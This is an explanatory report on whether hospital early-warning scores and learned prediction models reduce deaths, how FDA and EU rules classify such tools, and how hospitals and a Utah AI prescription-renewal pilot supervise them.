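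RISKINDEX had an AUROC of 0.84, while NEWS and two other standard scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. Doctors answered questions about how worried they were, how severe the illness seemed and whether the patient's death would surprise them, and their answers had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.76. But seeing RISKINDEX changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients. There were 45 deaths in each group, and admissions and lengths of stay were similar.

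These death counts alone are weak evidence, since they are compatible with the score preventing nearly a third of deaths or increasing deaths by half. The unchanged plans are more informative, because a score is unlikely to save patients if their treatment stays the same.

The timing probably explains much of this. Doctors saw the score only after examining the patient and making a preliminary plan. They also couldn't tell from the score what to do. A 25% risk of dying within a month could mean that a patient needs intensive care, or that the patient has advanced cancer and would rather go home. The score differed from what the doctor expected in about half of the cases, so it did supply new information, but the doctors didn't find it very useful.

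Tools seem to do better when their output is tied to a specific action. In the Canadian COACH trial, hospitals gave doctors decision support for patients with acute heart failure and arranged rapid follow-up. HCPLive reports that the risk of death or a cardiovascular hospital stay within 30 days was 12% lower. In a Chinese trial that ACP JournalWise summarises, software analysed brain scans to suggest the cause of a stroke and guided treatment. New strokes and other vascular events within a year fell from 5.5% to 4.0%, though deaths did not differ significantly. Both trials tested a package of care, so neither shows how much the prediction contributed.

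Even when the action to take is obvious, staff may not follow the advice. The Copenhagen dispatchers, for example, rarely acted adequately on alerts of cardiac arrest. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) gave Swedish dispatch nurses a learned risk score to help them decide which of several waiting patients should get the next free ambulance. The trial's main outcome was where that ambulance went, not how patients fared.

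A tool that changes what doctors do may not help their patients. In a randomised trial of 301 patients, AI feedback raised doctors' compliance with an American standard for sepsis care from 70.1% to 82.9%. Clinical Trials Arena reports no significant effect on intensive care admissions or deaths, though the trial was too small to rule one out. ReachMD's *PRONTO Trial* (2026) reports that adding a rapid blood test to NEWS2 didn't change how often patients with suspected sepsis got early antibiotics, yet fewer of them died within 28 days. A hospital that tracks only prescriptions or response times could therefore overestimate or underestimate a tool's benefit.

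### Fewer deaths in New Jersey

In July, RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, announced the results of a study in *NEJM AI*. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that had introduced the Epic Deterioration Index. The share of these patients who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 0.82 times what they had been.

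The software recalculates the index every 15 minutes. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that when the index passes 60 on its 100-point scale, the software sends an alert straight to the phones of the rapid response team, which brings critical care skills to the ward. It sends no alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a recent rapid response or sepsis alert. The share of high-risk stays with a call to the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

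The study compared patients before and after the rollout, so the estimated effect of the index includes the effect of anything else that improved in the meantime. A new sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths may have contributed. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* mentioned both when it described an earlier fall in deaths at the same hospital group, in 2024.

The fall from 23.1% to 18.6% is an odds ratio of 0.76. Adjusting for measured differences between the two groups of patients moved it to 0.82. Those differences therefore accounted for about a quarter of the apparent effect, and differences the researchers couldn't measure may account for more.

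The mix of patients counted as "high-risk" could also have changed. If nurses took readings more often after the rollout, they might have caught brief peaks in the index among less ill patients. Adding these patients to the group would lower its death rate without saving anyone. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because if 10% of the extra patients died, it would take about 520 of them for every 1,000 in the original group.

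The size of the fall in deaths is another reason for caution. An odds ratio of 0.82 corresponds to about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, and the team saw about 12 more patients per 100. If the extra visits alone caused the fall, they prevented about one death for every four visits, which would be remarkable. Some of the fall may have come from the team reaching its usual patients sooner, and some from changes unrelated to the index.

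The researchers attribute the benefit to the combination of staff education, greater awareness and alerts. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, said it was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The partnership took years to build. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a pilot at one hospital, where staff worked out how and when to send alerts before the other ten hospitals joined.

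### Earlier studies of automatic alerts

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a study of the same index at Stanford, had a stronger design. It used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above and just below an alert threshold. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is much like one whose score peaks at 65, but only the second triggers an alert. A sudden change in outcomes at 65 is therefore probably due to the alert and the staff's response.

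The analysis included 963 of the 9,938 patients on four wards. At the threshold, the share of patients who needed a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or treatment for cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points. The result applies only to patients near the threshold.

Stanford also counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas in New Jersey more calls were part of the plan. At Stanford, the alert prompted the patient's own nurses and doctors to confer. Fewer calls would be a clear benefit if this prevented crises, but much less of one if the nurses and doctors gave help that the response team would otherwise have given.

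Kaiser Permanente, an American health care group, measured deaths. Nurses at a remote centre screened its learned model's alerts and contacted the hospital's response team when they thought a patient needed a visit. Hospitals joined at different times, so researchers could compare flagged patients with similar patients at hospitals that were still waiting. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, found that the risk of death within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower with the programme (95% interval 10% to 22%). General improvements in care are less likely to distort this comparison than New Jersey's, although the order in which hospitals joined was not random. Counting deaths over 30 days also prevents hospitals from improving their figures just by discharging dying patients.

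Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a similar result from New York, where patients whose care team received alerts were 43% more likely to have their care stepped up and significantly less likely to die.

The strongest evidence for a learned model comes from a randomised trial of CONCERN, a system whose model analyses what nurses enter in patients' records. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the system, compared with 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower with the system, and unexpected transfers to intensive care were 25% more common.

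Nurses tend to check a patient more often when they are worried, so a model that analyses their entries partly measures their concern. Reflecting what clinicians already suspected was a fault in Epic's first sepsis model, because its alerts went to people who were already treating the patient. It may be useful in CONCERN, which can alert a doctor who doesn't yet share the nurse's worry. The CONCERN trial compared the system with usual care, so it doesn't show whether a points score with an equally good response would have done as well.

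### How a weak score can go with fewer deaths

The Epic index ranked patients less accurately than NEWS in Edelson and colleagues' comparison, yet the death rate at the New Jersey hospitals fell after they introduced it. Part of the explanation is that the index only had to improve on the hospitals' previous practice, which may not have been as good as NEWS with automatic alerts. The AUROC also covers every threshold, while the New Jersey teams used only one. Before the rollout, nearly a quarter of the patients who scored above that threshold died in hospital, so an alert identified gravely ill patients, even if another score would have identified more of them or identified them sooner.

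The response may also matter more than the trigger. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various alerts and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with them. That is close to the results for both scoring rules and learned models on hospital wards:

| Alert | Type of tool | Comparison | Deaths with the alert, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
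| NEWS or NEWS2 | Scoring rule | Mostly before and after | 0.79 (odds) |
| qSOFA, Saudi Arabia | Scoring rule | Randomised, stepped-wedge | 0.85 (risk) |
| Epic index, New Jersey | Learned model | Before and after | 0.82 (odds) |
| Kaiser Permanente's model | Learned model | Staggered rollout | 0.84 (risk) |
| CONCERN | Learned model | Randomised units | 0.64 (hazard) |

The first four results are very similar, even though the tools differ greatly in complexity. Perhaps any reasonable trigger works if it sends a skilled team to the bedside. But the weaker studies could also share a bias, since hospitals often introduce alerts while improving other things, and are more likely to publish results when a programme succeeds. We can't use the table to rank the tools, because the patients, outcomes and responses all differ.

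### A trial that would separate the tool from the team

Researchers could test whether the choice of tool matters by randomising whether a hand-added score or a learned model triggers alerts, while giving every ward the same response team and the same number of alerts. No published trial appears to have done this. MARS-ED measured the accuracy of RISKINDEX and NEWS on the same patients, but it randomised doctors' access only to RISKINDEX.

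Such a trial would have to be enormous if its main outcome were deaths. When its alarm threshold was set to match the specificity of a NEWS total of 7, eCART caught about 9 percentage points more of all deteriorations than NEWS did. If a visit from the team prevented a fifth of the deaths among those extra patients, total deaths would fall by about 1.8%. On wards where 3.1% of patients die, a trial would need roughly three million patients to detect that reduction reliably.

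A more practical trial would test whether a learned model can reduce false alarms without increasing deaths. Showing that deaths were no more than 10% higher would take about 77,000 patients, plus extra because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. SCREEN was nearly that large.

Researchers could also concentrate on the sickest patients. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) describes the published version of the Danish comparison of boosted trees with NEWS. Among patients with a NEWS total of 7 or more, the boosted trees correctly identified up to 78.1 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did, compared with 0.9 more among patients with totals of 4 or less. Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for high-risk patients, but that randomised trials still need to confirm that this saves lives. Trials are needed because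 a total of 7 already calls for an emergency response, so a better ranking would help these patients only if it changed whom the team saw first or what it did for them.

The most efficient design would run both tools silently on every patient and send the team as usual when both raised an alarm. When only the learned model raised one, the trial would randomly assign whether the team received it. If 10% of these patients died without the alarm and 8% with it, about 6,400 such patients would be enough to detect the difference. A second group of similar size could test alarms that only the scoring rule raised. Hospitals that use one tool already get no alarm for patients whom only the other would flag, so withholding some alarms would be easier to justify than it sounds, provided that nurses could still call the team for any patient who worried them.

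## How regulators and hospitals supervise the two

Until a trial separates the effect of the tool from the effect of the team using it, regulators and hospitals have to supervise both kinds of tool on weaker evidence. American device rules depend largely on what the software does and how fast a clinician must act on it, so a score that adds up seven items can be a regulated device while a much larger model is not. European AI law depends on how the formula was derived.

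### Four tests for exemption in the United States

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device in American law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four criteria. Exempt software must meet all of them:

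1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them.

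Criterion 1 excludes the networks that read heart tracings and mammograms, even if their makers explain them well. Criterion 3 allows a list of options but not a specific output or directive. The FDA's previous guidance (2022) counted a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the FDA has now deleted that statement.

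The FDA has also said it won't enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Such software is still legally a device, and FDA Law Blog points out that the agency can withdraw this leniency whenever it thinks it should.

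### What independent review means

Under Criterion 4, the FDA asks for less than the readable models Rudin demands. It recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show the facts relevant to the patient, including any missing data. This advice applies whether the method is an expert panel, a statistical model or AI, and "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary".

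A large model can therefore pass if its developer documents it well. The FDA describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram by analysing the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Doctors have plenty of time to consider its suggestions, but the program fails Criterion 4 because the developer doesn't properly disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and test data, and doesn't show which variables influenced each recommendation. The developer could fix these problems without making the model smaller. For a black box, though, showing the influential variables would probably mean adding an explanation afterwards, and such explanations can be wrong.

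Documentation doesn't help if the decision is urgent. The FDA thinks a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and it cites automation bias as a further reason for caution. Until January 2026 this consideration also counted under Criterion 3. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, confirm that it now belongs to Criterion 4. The FDA's examples show how much depends on time:

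| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future heart problems | Risk of a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time readings, to guide immediate action |
| Choice of care for chronic low back pain | Choice of care for acute back pain after an injury |

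The FDA also regulates software that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug, as well as software that analyses a patient's record and raises an alarm for sepsis. This applies however simple the calculation is. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", so it is unclear how soon a decision must be made to count as urgent.

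Urgency indicates how much harm an unnoticed mistake could do, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone can check the tool. A nurse can recompute a NEWS2 total in half a minute, even in an emergency, but a doctor with an entire afternoon can't tell from one patient that a heart risk equation overestimates risk by a third. Criterion 4 relies on individual clinicians to catch mistakes, so it offers little protection against poor calibration. For exempt tools, someone else has to collect the pooled outcomes needed to detect this problem.

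### NEWS on paper, in a calculator and as an alert

The FDA's guidance covers only software, so it doesn't apply to a nurse who fills in a NEWS chart on paper and adds up the points.

Suppose the nurse instead types the same readings into an app that returns the total. A separate FDA policy, from September 2022, covers apps that perform simple calculations which medical schools teach and clinicians routinely use. Its examples include the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, the APGAR score for newborns and the NIH Stroke Scale. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for these apps, and *Step 7* of its online guide for developers repeats the policy. NEWS isn't on the list, but an app that only adds up its points seems to fit the description. Doctors use the NIH Stroke Scale in emergencies, so urgency alone evidently doesn't disqualify such an app.

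Suppose the hospital's software takes the readings from the record, calculates NEWS and alerts a doctor when the total reaches 7. The FDA gives a very similar example, in which software analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to detect deterioration and alert a professional, and says it fails all four criteria. A NEWS alert might pass Criterion 1 on a ward where nurses take readings only a few times a day, because the FDA doesn't generally regard routine, occasional vital signs as a "pattern". But the alert would still support an urgent decision, so it would almost certainly be a device.

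The sum is the same in all three cases, but people are less likely to notice a mistake in the automatic version. A nurse waiting for an alert may not look at the readings, as they would have to when adding up a chart. A software error, like the one that affected QRISK2, could also reach many patients at once. The FDA therefore has good reason to treat the alert differently from the calculator, even though it puts automated NEWS in the same broad legal category as eCART.

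Not all medical devices need a full review before sale. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of devices in every class must generally register, follow quality rules and report certain problems. Most class II devices also need clearance before sale, and class III devices need full approval. A doctor who writes an app solely for use in their own practice doesn't count as a manufacturer, so colleagues may be the only people who check it.

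### Rules about records and discrimination

Two other sets of American rules sort tools differently. The first covers companies that want federal certification for their health record software. The US health department's 2024 rule, HTI-1, distinguishes evidence-based decision support from predictive decision support, which uses algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data. Companies had to give users information about both kinds of tool they supplied, but much more about the predictive ones, including how they were trained, tested and monitored.

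Whether a tool counts as predictive also doesn't depend on how simple it is. DASHI is a points list, but it would probably count as predictive because its points come from a regression on patient records. NEWS probably would not, because a committee chose its points. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the disclosure requirements, often called "model cards", as part of a wider cut to certification rules. A hospital that wants this information would be safer requiring it in the purchase contract than relying on certification.

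The other rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The 2024 version of the rule applies to any "automated or non-automated" tool that supports clinical decisions, so it covers paper charts as well as neural networks. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

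A search of this kind would find the old race term in the kidney equations. It would also find a version of NEWS with points for age, which the hospital could keep if it had good clinical reasons. But a list of inputs would not have exposed the commercial model that used cost as a stand-in for illness, because race wasn't among its inputs. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model, though the hospital has to compare patients' outcomes to find the problem.

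### Does a handwritten rule count as AI in Europe?

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The system may keep learning after release but doesn't have to. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) stress inference, which includes deriving a model from data during development. Following the Act's introductory text, the Commission excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

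On that basis, software that calculates NEWS is probably not AI. But the Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although people wrote their rules too, and the same guidelines mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". An expert system may count as AI because it chains many rules together to reach a conclusion, whereas a NEWS calculator only looks up points and adds them. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's commentary on an earlier draft, criticised the examples for lacking an obvious underlying logic.

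Scores fitted by a computer are harder to classify. The RiskSLIM algorithm selected the six items in 2HELPS2B and their points by searching patient data. The Commission considers how a system was built as well as how it runs, so an app that adds up those points could count as AI, even though an app that adds up NEWS does not. A developer could argue that the Commission also excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical learning rule can match.

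The most disputed part of the Commission's guidelines is their treatment of logistic regression. They exclude systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", on the grounds that these systems don't go beyond basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression falls within the Act when organisations use it to make decisions about people. The objection seems right for hospitals. Epic's first sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, and it would be odd for a law about risky AI to leave out such a model because its method is old. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

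A tool outside the AI Act's scope can still fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which covers software with a medical purpose whether people wrote its rules or an algorithm learned them from data. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess the maker's work before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A company selling automatic NEWS alerts to Danish hospitals would therefore have to comply with device law even if the software isn't AI.

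The table applies these rules to five tools. Most of the entries are probable readings rather than settled law:

| Tool | FDA | EU AI Act | EU device law |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS on paper | Outside the software guidance | Not a machine-based system | Not software |
| NEWS calculator | Rules probably not enforced | Probably not AI | Probably a device |
| NEWS as an automatic alert | Device | Probably not AI | Device |
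| Well-documented AI model of long-term heart risk | Rules probably not enforced | High-risk AI | Device |
| Boosted-tree deterioration alert | Device | High-risk AI | Device |

### When the EU's high-risk duties begin

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent assessment. Its maker must then manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to staff with suitable training and authority.

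None of these duties applies yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in July 2026 to allow time, according to the European Parliament, for the necessary standards and support to be put in place. For AI in products such as medical devices, Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new date as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. For stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software for triaging emergency patients, the new date is 2 December 2027.

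According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties will apply to stand-alone systems already on the market by that date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A supplier of triage software might therefore remain exempt if it lets an old model drift, but lose the exemption if it rebuilds the model to restore its accuracy.

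The amendments could also reduce overlap with device law. Orrick reports that the Commission will be able to limit how far the AI Act's requirements apply where sector rules already contain equivalent requirements for AI. Until then, European hospitals that buy a learned model will have to rely mainly on device law and their own checks.

### What hospitals do themselves

A regulator can decide whether a company may sell a tool, but only the hospital can find out how the tool performs on its wards. Some hospitals start by running the tool silently and comparing its scores with what happens to patients, as in the Massachusetts study of Epic's second sepsis model. The hospital can also use this comparison to set the threshold, which it can't safely copy from another hospital.

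After launch, the hospital needs two kinds of monitoring, because some faults show up much faster than others. If a model that has been catching 80% of deteriorations slips to 70%, the hospital needs data on about 137 deteriorations to have a good chance of telling the drop apart from bad luck. The seven American hospitals that Edelson and colleagues studied averaged about 43 deteriorations a month each, so one hospital would need about three months.

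A hospital can detect a broken data feed within a day. If a model normally raises 20 alarms a day, and the alarms are independent, eight or fewer would occur by chance on only about two days in 1,000. Counts of alarms and missing inputs therefore belong on a daily report, but one hospital's data can support a review of accuracy only about every few months.

A scoring rule is a useful benchmark for the model, even if staff no longer act on the score. If the model's sensitivity falls while the score's stays level, the likely cause is the model, its software or one of its extra inputs. If both fall, the patients may have changed, or staff may be taking readings late. The hospital shouldn't read too much into a steady gap between the two, because successful treatment after the model's alarms makes the model look less accurate than it is. This bias should be fairly constant as long as staff respond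 to alarms in the same way, so a change in the gap is more informative than its size.

The hospital also has to decide what staff should do when the two disagree. Take 1,000 hypothetical patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate:

| Who raises the alarm | Patients | Deteriorate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and score | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| Model only | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| Score only | 100 | 4 | 4% |
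| Neither | 750 | 4 | 0.5% |

Sending the response team to everyone flagged by either tool would find four more deteriorating patients than following the model alone, but it would also cause 96 more false alarms. That is 24 false alarms for each extra patient found, slightly too many if the hospital accepts at most 19. But a quick look from a senior nurse takes much less staff time than a team visit, so it could be worthwhile for the patients whom only the score flags. Each hospital can fill in this table from its own silent run. An English hospital would also have to follow the national rules on responding to NEWS2.

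Reviewers can learn more from individual cases in which the tools disagreed. A patient flagged only by the model may have had a rising breathing rate that the chart didn't capture, which is a reason to trust the model more. Or the patient may already have been on the way to intensive care, which suggests that the model is repeating decisions staff have already made.

NEWS can serve as a fallback when a learned model such as eCART fails, but switching to it can add to the response team's workload. In Edelson and colleagues' comparison, NEWS raised alarms for 56% more patients than eCART at about the same sensitivity. A hospital that switched from eCART to NEWS during a software failure would need enough staff for the extra alarms, or would have to raise the threshold and miss more patients. It should decide which to do before a failure happens. It also needs a paper version of NEWS, because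 automatic NEWS scoring may depend on the same record system as the model.

### A prescribing pilot in Utah

Another way to supervise a model that nobody can fully interpret is to limit what it may do and relax human review in stages, as Utah is doing. In a pilot there, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions, but a human doctor must issue the first one. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that 190 common drugs are eligible, while painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs are not.

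A list of the drugs an AI may renew gives regulators some of the oversight that a readable model would. Even if they can't follow the AI's reasoning, they can judge the worst harm that each drug on the list could do. The list limits the harm from a bad decision, but it can't stop the AI from renewing a drug that no longer suits the patient.

According to PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff*, the AI system checks each refill request against rules that clinicians wrote and regulators approved, logs every decision and refers cases outside its limits to a human. The learned system therefore handles requests within rules that people can read.

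Accounts of the review stages differ. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which about 10% are checked at random. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Either way, the stages are short for detecting rare errors. If physicians find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, and after 1,250 without one it could be as high as about 0.24%. These figures assume that physicians notice every error. Checking 10% of renewals would also find rare errors slowly. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, reviewers would see an average of one dangerous case per 10,000 renewals.

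Early results are reassuring but limited. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that neither the company nor the public has reported a serious safety incident. This is weak evidence, because patients may not realise that a renewal was a mistake. The cases in which the AI and its supervising clinicians disagreed are more informative. Doctronic rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk", though it would be better for someone outside the company to rate them. Outside testers who deliberately tried to make the system fail found potential weaknesses.

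Utah's permission doesn't settle the system's status under federal law. The FDA considers software a device if it gives recommendations to patients rather than to health professionals.

Legal responsibility is also unsettled. A pharmacy expert told Drug Topics (2026) that a Doctronic physician will still appear as the prescriber in later phases, when the AI decides alone. The expert also said Doctronic accepts that it and its physicians are liable. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether a company behind such an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Naming a physician who hasn't read the prescription gives the patient someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to catch a mistake.
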